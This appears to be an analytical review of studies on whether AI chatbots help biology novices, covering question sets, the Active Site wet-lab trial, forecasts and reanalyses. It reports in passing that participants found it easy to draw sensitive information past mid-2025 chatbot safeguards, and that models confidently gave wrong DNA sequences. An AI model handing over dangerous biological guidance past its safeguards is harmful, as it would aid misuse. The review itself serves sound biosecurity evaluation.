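The researchers also accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions. Three of the ten marking criteria for the sixth part depended on that section, so the researchers graded participants on the other seven. This flaw matters less than the others here because both arms had the same incomplete instructions, which makes it unlikely to explain why chatbots gave no advantage. It mainly spoils the comparison between people and standalone models, because the researchers marked the models on all ten criteria.

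Finally, only about 15 people did the task, or seven or eight in each arm if they were evenly divided. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the arms would have to be at least about 0.3 for a comparison of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The true effect of the chatbots could therefore have been a sizeable gain or loss.

The participants' scientific backgrounds do not explain the missing advantage well. People from the same group did three programming tasks related to biology, and chatbots helped a great deal with two of them. On one of those two, the average score was 0.778 with chatbots and 0.167 without. On the third task, everyone scored zero, with or without chatbots.

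A better test of the retrieval explanation would compare people who have a chatbot, the paper, both, or neither. In the group with both, the chatbot could read the paper too. If chatbots mostly help people find sources, they should improve answers a lot for people without the paper but only a little for people with it. If the improvement is large even for people with the paper, chatbots must also be helping them understand and apply what they read.

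### What did the chatbots help with?

After each task, Zhang and colleagues asked people in the chatbot arm which kind of help had been most useful. The most common answer was explaining concepts (35%), followed by retrieving information (25%). Only 12% chose detecting errors.

The researchers concluded instead that correcting errors, and secondarily consulting sources, may explain the gains better than explanation or information gathering does. They used a language model to mark certain features of participants' written responses, with the study arm hidden. According to their statistical model, having a chatbot raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67. It also raised the share that listed sources by 16 points. It made no significant difference to "independent explanation" or "independent research".

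This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the researchers define independent research as research done without a language model, and independent explanation as the participant's own reasoning. Neither measures the explanations or facts a chatbot supplied, so the lack of change in them doesn't show that this help was unimportant. A different measure, of responses that explained how a biological process works, rose by about 21 points in the chatbot arm.

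The 37-point rise in error correction is also surprising, because the study's simpler counts show that only 17% of participants in the chatbot arm made at least one major correction, compared with 10% in the internet arm. Zhang and colleagues warn against using these counts to compare the arms, but the low count in the chatbot arm is hard to reconcile with such a large rise. The measure also does not distinguish people who fixed their own mistakes from people who fixed mistakes that a chatbot had introduced.

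The participants could also be wrong, since a clear explanation is satisfying whether or not it leads to the right answer. But their comments suggest why they valued explanation. One person in the internet arm wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand and that a chatbot could have simplified the terms. That person had found sources but had trouble judging and using them.

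The kinds of help overlap. One participant used a chatbot for retrieval, explanation and error detection on a single question. The participant had it write out and explain a laboratory procedure, checked which of the answer choices appeared in the procedure, and then asked the chatbot to check the result. The participants' ranking fits the evidence at least as well as the researchers', but the study cannot really show which is right.

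The finding on safeguards also calls for caution. The study's abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the chatbots. In fact, their written responses just showed no sign of difficulty, and people do not write down everything that annoys them. The percentages also correspond to counts out of 77, in a study of 57 people, so some people must appear more than once. And the language model that marked the responses recorded chatbot refusals for 22% of the internet arm, which had no chatbots. The safeguards of mid-2025 probably did little to hold these participants back, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 89.6%.

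### Ten people and some very well-written questions

All the results on the six written sets come from the same ten people. Hundreds of answers from ten people are less informative than the same number from hundreds of people, because a few unusually good or bad users of chatbots can shift the average. Some participants in the study had worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, and someone who had never used a chatbot might have gained less. One participant's notes also mention past work in a wet lab, so they may not all have been complete novices in biology.

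Participants knew when they had a chatbot, which is unavoidable in such a study. The ten who alternated also knew what they were missing when they did not have one, and in several comments from the internet arm, participants described how much easier a chatbot would have made things. People who believe this may give up sooner without one, which would lower the internet arm's scores and exaggerate the chatbots' benefit.

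Another flaw probably favored web search instead. A few people found questions from two of the public sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers early for one set and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. Anyone who looked anyway would have had an advantage with either tool, but search engines are particularly good at finding pages that contain an exact question.

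The larger difficulty is that the experienced virologist who wrote each test question had already done much of the novice's work by choosing which details to include, describing them in the right vocabulary and listing the possible answers. The novice could paste all of this into a chatbot, and the notes show that about 80% of participants in the chatbot arm asked for a direct answer at least once. A novice whose own experiment has failed must herself notice what is odd about the result, decide what is worth mentioning and describe it well enough for the chatbot to help. SecureBio acknowledges the objection that asking a good troubleshooting question already takes expertise, and replies that manuals and chatbots can bring a beginner to the point where she gets stuck. That may be true, but these questions start at that point, so they do not test whether a beginner would reach it.

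A person working in a laboratory also has to decide which answers to act on. Participants with chatbots were more confident than those in the internet arm, and their confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether they were right. Even so, when they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet arm. Acting on a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste weeks, although a failed experiment gives the person a reason to doubt the answer, and these participants had no such feedback.

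## Do chatbots help novices at the laboratory bench?

A novice with correct written instructions still has to carry them out. Some researchers think untrained people fail at this step, because people learn laboratory skills from one another and no text can replace that. Others think clear enough instructions would be sufficient. In the one large trial at the bench, novices with chatbots finished the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

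### How much laboratory skill fits into words?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that detailed instructions have never been enough to make a biological weapon. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, then sent full protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. The staff could not make progress until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of experiments.

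In her account, some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not know that she has it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, because no member held all of it. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. She argues that a chatbot only adds more written instructions. A user without the skill can't tell which instructions are wrong, and can't adapt the right ones to their own equipment. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes a similar argument based on the muscle memory and trained senses that delicate procedures require.

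In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons development needs tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They list what they call the elements of success in a technical project, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these in words. In their tests, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

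This evidence is weaker than it first seems. Making explosives does not test the skills needed to keep an organism alive and uncontaminated. The Norwegian is also a single case, and people know about him because he succeeded. Brent and McKelvey assessed conversations. Accurate instructions show that someone can write the procedure down, which Ouagrham-Gormley would accept, but not that a beginner could follow it.

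The Belfer Center at Harvard also expects language models to substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. SecureBio describes the tacit knowledge that science relies on as "hard-to-find", which suggests that at least some of it can be found. Jasper Götting's idea that it may be written down in scattered pieces also suggests this.

Some of this disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means knowledge that people cannot put into words, a chatbot that works only in words cannot supply it, and the only open question is how much of it a given job requires. Starting up a Soviet weapons factory and growing cells in a well-stocked laboratory may require very different amounts. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video, for example, can show a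 hand movement that is hard to describe in writing.

A trial can test part of this argument by measuring how far novices get without a teacher and whether they get further with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Before 2026, the few public studies of people doing hands-on work with chatbots were very small or very short. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit. From late June to late August 2025, 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, a third in other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest in the humanities or other fields.

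The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot reproduce unaided. The last was measuring the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

The participants received goals but no protocol, no explanation of the equipment and no instructions on which materials to use. The list they ordered from included materials they did not need. They were trained only in safety and in how to use chatbots. Both groups received the chatbot training, which lasted four hours and took place before random assignment. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

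People in the chatbot arm could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that screen conversations for dangerous content) switched off. People in the internet arm could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. Someone without a chatbot would normally ask another person about a puzzling result, so this baseline was somewhat poorer than the real internet, which, if anything, should have made the chatbots look better.

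AI companies had an indirect stake in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. The team also registered its main measure before the participants started and its analysis plan before anyone learned who had been in which group, which left little room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

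### What the novices managed

The table shows how many people succeeded at each task. The numbers of people follow from the percentages that the team published.

| Task | Internet arm (76 people) | Chatbot arm (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
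| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture, where 68.8% of people in the chatbot arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without a chatbot. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test was one-sided, meaning it looked only for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also checks whether chatbots lower the success rate, would give about 0.1. The risk ratio was 1.25, and a simple calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.6. People in the chatbot arm also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

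The result becomes significant (p = 0.025) when the comparison includes only people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of these, 40 of 64 succeeded with the internet and 51 of 64 with chatbots. Excluding people after random assignment can mislead if a chatbot affects who stays, but nearly equal numbers dropped out of the two arms. A larger concern is that the study tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one p-value of 0.025 is not very surprising. Chatbots probably helped people grow cells, by a modest amount.

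The internet arm's result in cell culture also bears on the dispute about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because it requires keeping microbes out and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the people with neither a mentor nor a chatbot managed it. They may well have acquired tacit knowledge by trial and error over weeks of practice, but for this task at least, they didn't need anyone to teach it to them.

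The result for molecular cloning was the opposite. Much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right materials, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Such choices ought to suit a chatbot, because they are closer to desk work than to manual skill. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The UK AI Security Institute found a related weakness when it tested models without human users that year. Those models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but struggled to put together a complete design.

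The headline result depended largely on cloning. Of the people who produced the virus, five of nine in the internet arm had also succeeded at cloning, compared with four of 14 in the chatbot arm. If a few more of those 14 had succeeded at cloning, the chatbot arm would have finished ahead, and commentators would have drawn the opposite conclusion, even though the difference would still have been within the range of chance.

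In its summary, Active Site describes the chance of finishing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives one or two finishers per arm, but the actual numbers were five and four. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, partly because they had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. Random assignment spreads such people evenly on average, but with so few of them, one or two extra in either arm can decide the outcome.

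### Can partial progress fill the gap?

Most participants failed the harder tasks, but some failed much later than others. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm completed each one. The chatbot arm led at 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently.)

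The chatbot group's lead at 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps were not separate experiments. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. People with chatbots were more likely to start a task at all, which is enough to put them ahead at many later steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that chatbots helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence of some benefit.

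Chatbots may mostly help novices get started. Participants in the chatbot arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Starting sooner with the wrong materials still leaves more time for another attempt, which helps when attempts are unlimited.

The team also used a Bayesian model to analyze all five tasks together. Such a model starts from assumptions about what effects are likely and updates them with the data. The team assumed that each person has some general ability that carries over between tasks, and that the chatbots' effects on different tasks are related. Tasks with many successes, such as cell culture, therefore influence the estimates for tasks with few.

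For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. For a similar task that was not in the trial, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People often quote the second figure as though it described the trial's own tasks.

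The observed ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, an apparent small loss, but the statistical model estimated a gain. Drawing on the other tasks is legitimate, because they do contain information and nine successes are too few for a good estimate. But the result depends on how well help with growing cells predicts help with joining DNA, and the wrong sequences suggest that in mid-2025 it predicted rather little. The team also devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It did try several versions of the model, which gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

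### What the trial rules out

Even if chatbots doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, nearly two out of three trials like this one would show no significant effect. This trial's null result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do not help.

The study is no better as evidence of uplift. It found no gain on its main measure, and the favourable estimates come from partial progress, one task whose result fell just short of statistical significance, and an analysis that the team planned late. Both intervals for the core sequence, 0.24 to 2.62 from the counts alone and 0.69 to 2.35 from the model, include a substantial reduction in success as well as a doubling.

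The trial is much more informative about the absolute success rate than about the risk ratio. Four of the 77 people in the chatbot arm succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. Under these conditions, at least five in six novices with the best chatbots of mid-2025 would fail to finish the sequence in eight weeks. This contradicts the claim that those chatbots could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist over a summer, whatever the risk ratio was.

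Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set anything up or combine the separate tasks into one project, and their cloning task was simpler than most real ones. Completing all three tasks therefore fell well short of building a virus. But participants also had at most 156 hours, were not supposed to study the subject at home and could not ask anyone for help. Someone with a year would get further, and nobody knows whether chatbots would help more or less over that time. Ouagrham-Gormley would add that this kind of laboratory work is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that large-scale production and dissemination require different skills.

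### The forecasts

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts for finishing all three core tasks, along with the rates the trial's organisers had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

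| | Internet arm | Chatbot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial surprised the experts mainly because novices succeeded less often than they had forecast. They forecast a success rate of 27% for the chatbot arm, and four successes in 77 is far too few to be plausibly consistent with that. Their forecast of 12% for the internet arm is still plausible, since five successes in 76 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The data also don't exclude the uplift that the forecasts implied. Going from 12% to 27% is a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside both intervals for the core sequence, though close to the top of the narrower one.

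The virologists knew the work best but overestimated the novices most. This may be because people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how many ways there are to get it wrong, which would be a sign of tacit knowledge. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double their original estimate, which suggests that most of them think other obstacles,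 or a shortage of people who would try, also limit the risk.

### The most helpful resource was YouTube

Participants in both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and even those with several chatbots to choose from rated it above all of them. This supports the sceptics, because the videos are public, free and easy to find. It also fits the idea that demonstration conveys some skills better than text does, since the people who grew cells without a teacher had, in a sense, been taught by the videos.

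However, this compares YouTube with each chatbot separately. Participants who found chatbots in general most useful might have split their approval among Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, leaving YouTube at the top of the list. People in the chatbot arm did use language models more often than any single internet source. It would have been fairer to ask them to rank chatbots as a group against videos as a group.

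Over the summer, between the second week and the eighth, people with chatbots also came to think the chatbots helped less, while people without them became more confident that a chatbot would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so a worse overall mood in the chatbot group does not explain the difference. Researchers have since gone back to the chat transcripts to find out what went wrong.

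### Ten people in Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, had found a difference in the chatbots' favour. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten colleagues who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which is a common task in biological research and takes about three days.

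Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four out of five with ChatGPT and two out of five without. However, the paper reports three out of five for the group without ChatGPT and does not explain the extra success.

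Staff also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes with writing a better prompt, so the totals do not show how many would have finished alone. The team accepts that the study was too small to establish an effect. It also concluded that the task was too easy, because people without a chatbot could mostly complete it, and recommends tasks that almost nobody in the internet arm can do. Active Site's experience shows that a task can also be too hard, because when hardly anyone in either arm succeeds, there is again little to compare.

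The study's observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. This mistake is a small example of Ouagrham-Gormley's point that general instructions have to fit the equipment being used. It also shows how quickly a particular failing can disappear when the model changes.

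### The British laboratory studies

The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the protocol-writing trial in which chatbots gave a large advantage, has also run hands-on studies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* devotes two sentences to the hands-on studies. It states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

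The institute does not give the number of participants or the success rate, describe the tasks, or mention a group without a model. The first sentence would also be true of Active Site's trial, where four novices with chatbots completed a hard sequence of tasks. Five novices without chatbots also completed it, and the chatbot group's result would look alarming without that comparison.

The link between use and success is also ambiguous. Chatbots may help the people who use them most. But keen participants probably ask more questions and work harder at the bench, and someone whose experiment is going well has more stages to ask about. In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of chatbots were somewhat more likely to succeed, but the interval included both no relationship and a negative one. The institute said in 2025 that it aimed to release more of this work.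 A table showing how many people were in each group and how many succeeded would be enough to make its claim useful.

### Why the trials lag behind the models

AI companies released four frontier models during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only after the trial was well under way. The paper came out six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5.

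One of the trial's organisers explains the delay in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took four people more than a year, most of it spent designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of creating some of the leading sets of biology questions. The organiser thinks a shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

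METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quick tests for the models released in between. The trials would show how far to trust the quick tests. Most of the cost comes from setting up a trial and finding participants, so adding another model is cheap. A permanent trial could keep enrolling people as new models came out. The first trial should also make later ones easier to plan, because researchers now have some idea of how often novices succeed without AI.

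This would work only if a company could act on a bad result. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, though it will have run a higher risk for a few months. It cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence for those models has to come before release, when a trial this long is hardest to fit in.

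As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what would happen if Active Site repeated its trial. The median forecast was that 7% of the chatbot arm would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The forecasters had just learned that their previous guesses were too high, and they may have overcorrected. Cloning was the only task at which the chatbot arm did worse than the internet arm, and much of the trouble there came from wrong sequences and wrong materials. Newer models are much more likely to have eliminated these desk-work mistakes than mistakes that depend on a novice's hands.

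## Why do people get less from chatbots than the chatbots can give?

Most of the studies so far compare people who have a chatbot with people who do not. Zhang and colleagues' results also show that novices with chatbots scored lower than the best chatbot did alone. When the researchers gave molecular biology questions straight to language models, the best model scored 0.492. Novices who could put the same questions to several models averaged 0.253, although they had at least 90 minutes per question and could have copied a model's answer in two minutes. On LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, the best model scored 0.605 and the novices with chatbots scored 0.422.

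The gap matters because tests of models on their own are quick and cheap, and the Hindustan Times reports that their results have influenced AI companies' decisions to add safeguards. If people get only half of what a model can give, these tests overstate what a novice can do with it. But if the shortfall is easy to remove, the tests may predict what novices will be able to do next year better than this year's trials do.

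### How big is the gap?

Part of the gap comes from comparing the novices with the best model, chosen after the answers were marked. The novices had no way of knowing which model that would be. When Zhang and colleagues instead compare the novices with the average standalone model on the human pathogen questions, the scores are almost identical, at 0.413 for the novices and 0.411 for the models.

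People with chatbots clearly did better than any model alone on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. The novices scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model and 0.107 for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a chatbot is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The test conditions could also explain the gap. The researchers cut this set short because some participants had found its questions online. The novices could also search the web, whereas the models got each question once.

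The virology questions allow a rough estimate of how much help went unused. Novices scored 0.051 with the internet and 0.277 with chatbots, while OpenAI's o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 0.438 alone in SecureBio's testing. Suppose a novice submits o3's answer to a share f of the questions and does only as well as the internet arm on the rest. Then

0.438f + 0.051(1 − f) = 0.277,

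so f ≈ 0.58. It is as if the novices took the model's answer on about six questions in ten and ignored it on the other four. What they really did was surely messier. Some of them asked weaker models, and all-or-nothing scoring punishes small changes. Someone who accepts five of a model's six judgements and changes the sixth loses the whole mark if the model was right.

### What the laboratory notebooks showed

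Zhang and colleagues' novices only had to give an answer. In a laboratory, a failure can come from bad advice or from clumsy hands, and when chatbots gave novices no clear advantage in the Active Site trial, many people blamed the hands. In November 2026 a team from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, described by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

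The team examined molecular cloning, the one task at which the chatbot arm had done slightly worse than the internet arm. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose which of 17 pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. They could do this planning on a computer, and the team expected chatbots to be good at it if users gave them enough context.

In the trial's original count, 60 of the 77 people in the chatbot arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make the correct products, so the hands-on work looks like the main obstacle.

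But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and still had to know which to use. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt (including the four already counted as wrong), and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked.

| Chatbot arm, people who requested materials | Original count | Count from notebooks |
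|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces or wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Workable plan, but failed later | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

According to the original count, 44 of the 48 failures came after the choice of materials, but the notebooks show that only 17 did. Most of these people made a wrong decision that they could have got right at a desk, and the transcripts show that the models often gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift, which need not mean that manual skill is a fixed barrier.

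If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The internet arm had 14, so the risk ratio for cloning would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This is close to a best case, because people who found the right plan were probably more careful at the bench too, and some of the other 31 would have failed with any plan. The 41% is also uncertain, because 12 successes among 29 people are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

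Counting only the last attempt may also attribute too many failures to poor planning. Someone who chose the right pieces, failed at the lab work and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having planned badly. And a notebook shows which pieces a person used, but not whether a chatbot suggested them or the person misread its advice.

The recount covers just the chatbot arm. People with only the internet faced the same choice and may have got it wrong just as often. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but the notebooks show that this measure is unreliable. Researchers would need the same count from the internet arm's notebooks to find out whether chatbots led people into more planning mistakes than search engines did.

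SecureBio was not neutral on this question, since it had already published a piece about "the myth of the tacit knowledge barrier". Still, the recount relies mostly on what participants wrote down at the time, and it's hard to see how the 29 could go back up to 56.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and handle poorly written prompts much better. Joe Torres of the trial team told the Hindustan Times that invented sequences also seemed less common in newer models. Both findings are about the quality of the models' advice, and a follow-up trial that Active Site had scheduled for later in 2026 should show what novices do with that advice.

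### Questions with the important part left out

A model can only use what the user tells it. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to suggest what might be wrong and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots from 2024, and the others used whatever they normally would.

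When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. People who relied on their usual sources chose the right course of action about as often as chatbot users, and named a relevant condition more often.

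In 16 of 30 conversations that the team examined in detail, the user's first message left out relevant information. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of cases or slightly more, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full description. In about half of those cases, users then left the right condition out of their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

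These participants had every relevant detail in writing, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the details herself. Unlike a doctor, most chatbots of the time also didn't ask a list of questions before giving an opinion.

A photograph can show a chatbot details that the user would not think to describe. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants in the chatbot arm apparently never uploaded one, although this figure excludes uploads to Claude, which the researchers could not count. Participants who uploaded more images were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. For each standard deviation increase in the number of images uploaded, the odds of success were 0.95 times as high, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. People may send more pictures when their cells are dying, which would hide any benefit.

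The same problem affects the data on heavy use. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Heavy users did not do reliably better. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that using chatbots well requires more skill than the participants had. That may be right, but participants who reported more chatbot experience before the trial did no better at cell culture either, and everyone had received four hours of training. If participants did lack a skill, using chatbots a lot does not seem to provide it.

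Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, both with chatbots (odds ratio 1.84) and without (1.95). The estimates are imprecise, but there is no sign that chatbots made up for differences in ability.

### Wrong answers that look right

Models from mid-2025 often gave wrong sequences as confidently as correct ones. A trained biologist might spot the errors, but, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues, a user without that skill cannot.

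Experiments outside biology support her. The newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) describes secondhand a Wharton experiment in which people accepted the answers of a model set up to be wrong 80% of the time. The car shoppers who trusted a chatbot's wrong figure for cargo space could have found the right one in a minute, but checking a piece of DNA against a design is much harder for someone who doesn't understand the design.

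A failed experiment gives the user a reason to doubt the chatbot's advice, but a beginner whose cloning fails may not be able to tell whether the plan was wrong or she carried it out badly. If the plan was wrong but she blames her technique, she will try the same plan again, more carefully.

This may help explain why chatbot users in the Active Site trial lost faith in their chatbots between the second week and the eighth. They had learned that the chatbots were often wrong, which is much less useful than knowing which answers were wrong, because a person who distrusts a chatbot in general discards its good advice along with the bad.

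### Right answers that people do not use

Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their own study. Of the participants with chatbots, 83.1% tried to verify an answer, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. However, a language model did much of the marking behind these figures, and its marking produced some odd results elsewhere in the study. People may also defer more on questions where the answer looks obvious. Still, the pattern fits the gap between 0.492 and 0.253 fairly well.

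The novices had good reason to doubt o3, which on its own was wrong more often than right on the virology questions, but they had no better answers of their own. A novice who is right 5% of the time will nearly always lose marks by overruling a model that is right 44% of the time.

On a test that penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank, the best policy is to copy the chatbot's answer. In a laboratory, copying could waste two weeks whenever the chatbot is wrong, so doubt is useful if it leads to an easy check, such as trying the plan on a small scale or using a second model to look for flaws. The gap between what chatbots can give and what people get from them on written questions may therefore overstate how badly people use chatbots when mistakes matter more.

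### Is text the wrong medium?

The novices' high opinion of YouTube suggests another possible cause, that laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. If this were the main problem, chatbots should have helped least with the most physical tasks and most with the paperwork, but the results were closer to the reverse. People with chatbots needed a median of five attempts to succeed at the warm-up task of measuring small volumes of liquid, compared with eight for people without, and they also grew cells sooner. They did worst, relative to the internet arm, at cloning, where much of the difficulty was choosing from a list.

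Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise attributes the modest benefits partly to help with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. A beginner can learn from a video how to hold an instrument, then ask a chatbot why her measurements keep coming out low. People in the chatbot arm kept watching videos, so the trial cannot show how they would have managed with text alone, but it gives little reason to think that text held them back.

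### Learning less along the way

Even when a chatbot's answer is correct, users may understand the subject less well than if they had searched the web. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. Participants learned about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else.

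People who had read the summaries felt they had learned less deeply. Their advice was sparser and less original, and other people were less inclined to follow it. This happened even when the summaries and the links contained the same core facts, and adding live web links to the summaries did not eliminate the difference. Melumad and Yun think this happens because a summary spares the reader the work of finding sources and fitting them together.

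A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Students who used ChatGPT found the work less demanding than those who used Google, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations.

Other studies comparing chatbots with search, on politics and vaccine safety, found that people learned about as much from either. Melumad and Yun may have found a difference because they looked at what people could write afterwards in their own words, while the other studies mainly tested whether people came away with correct beliefs.

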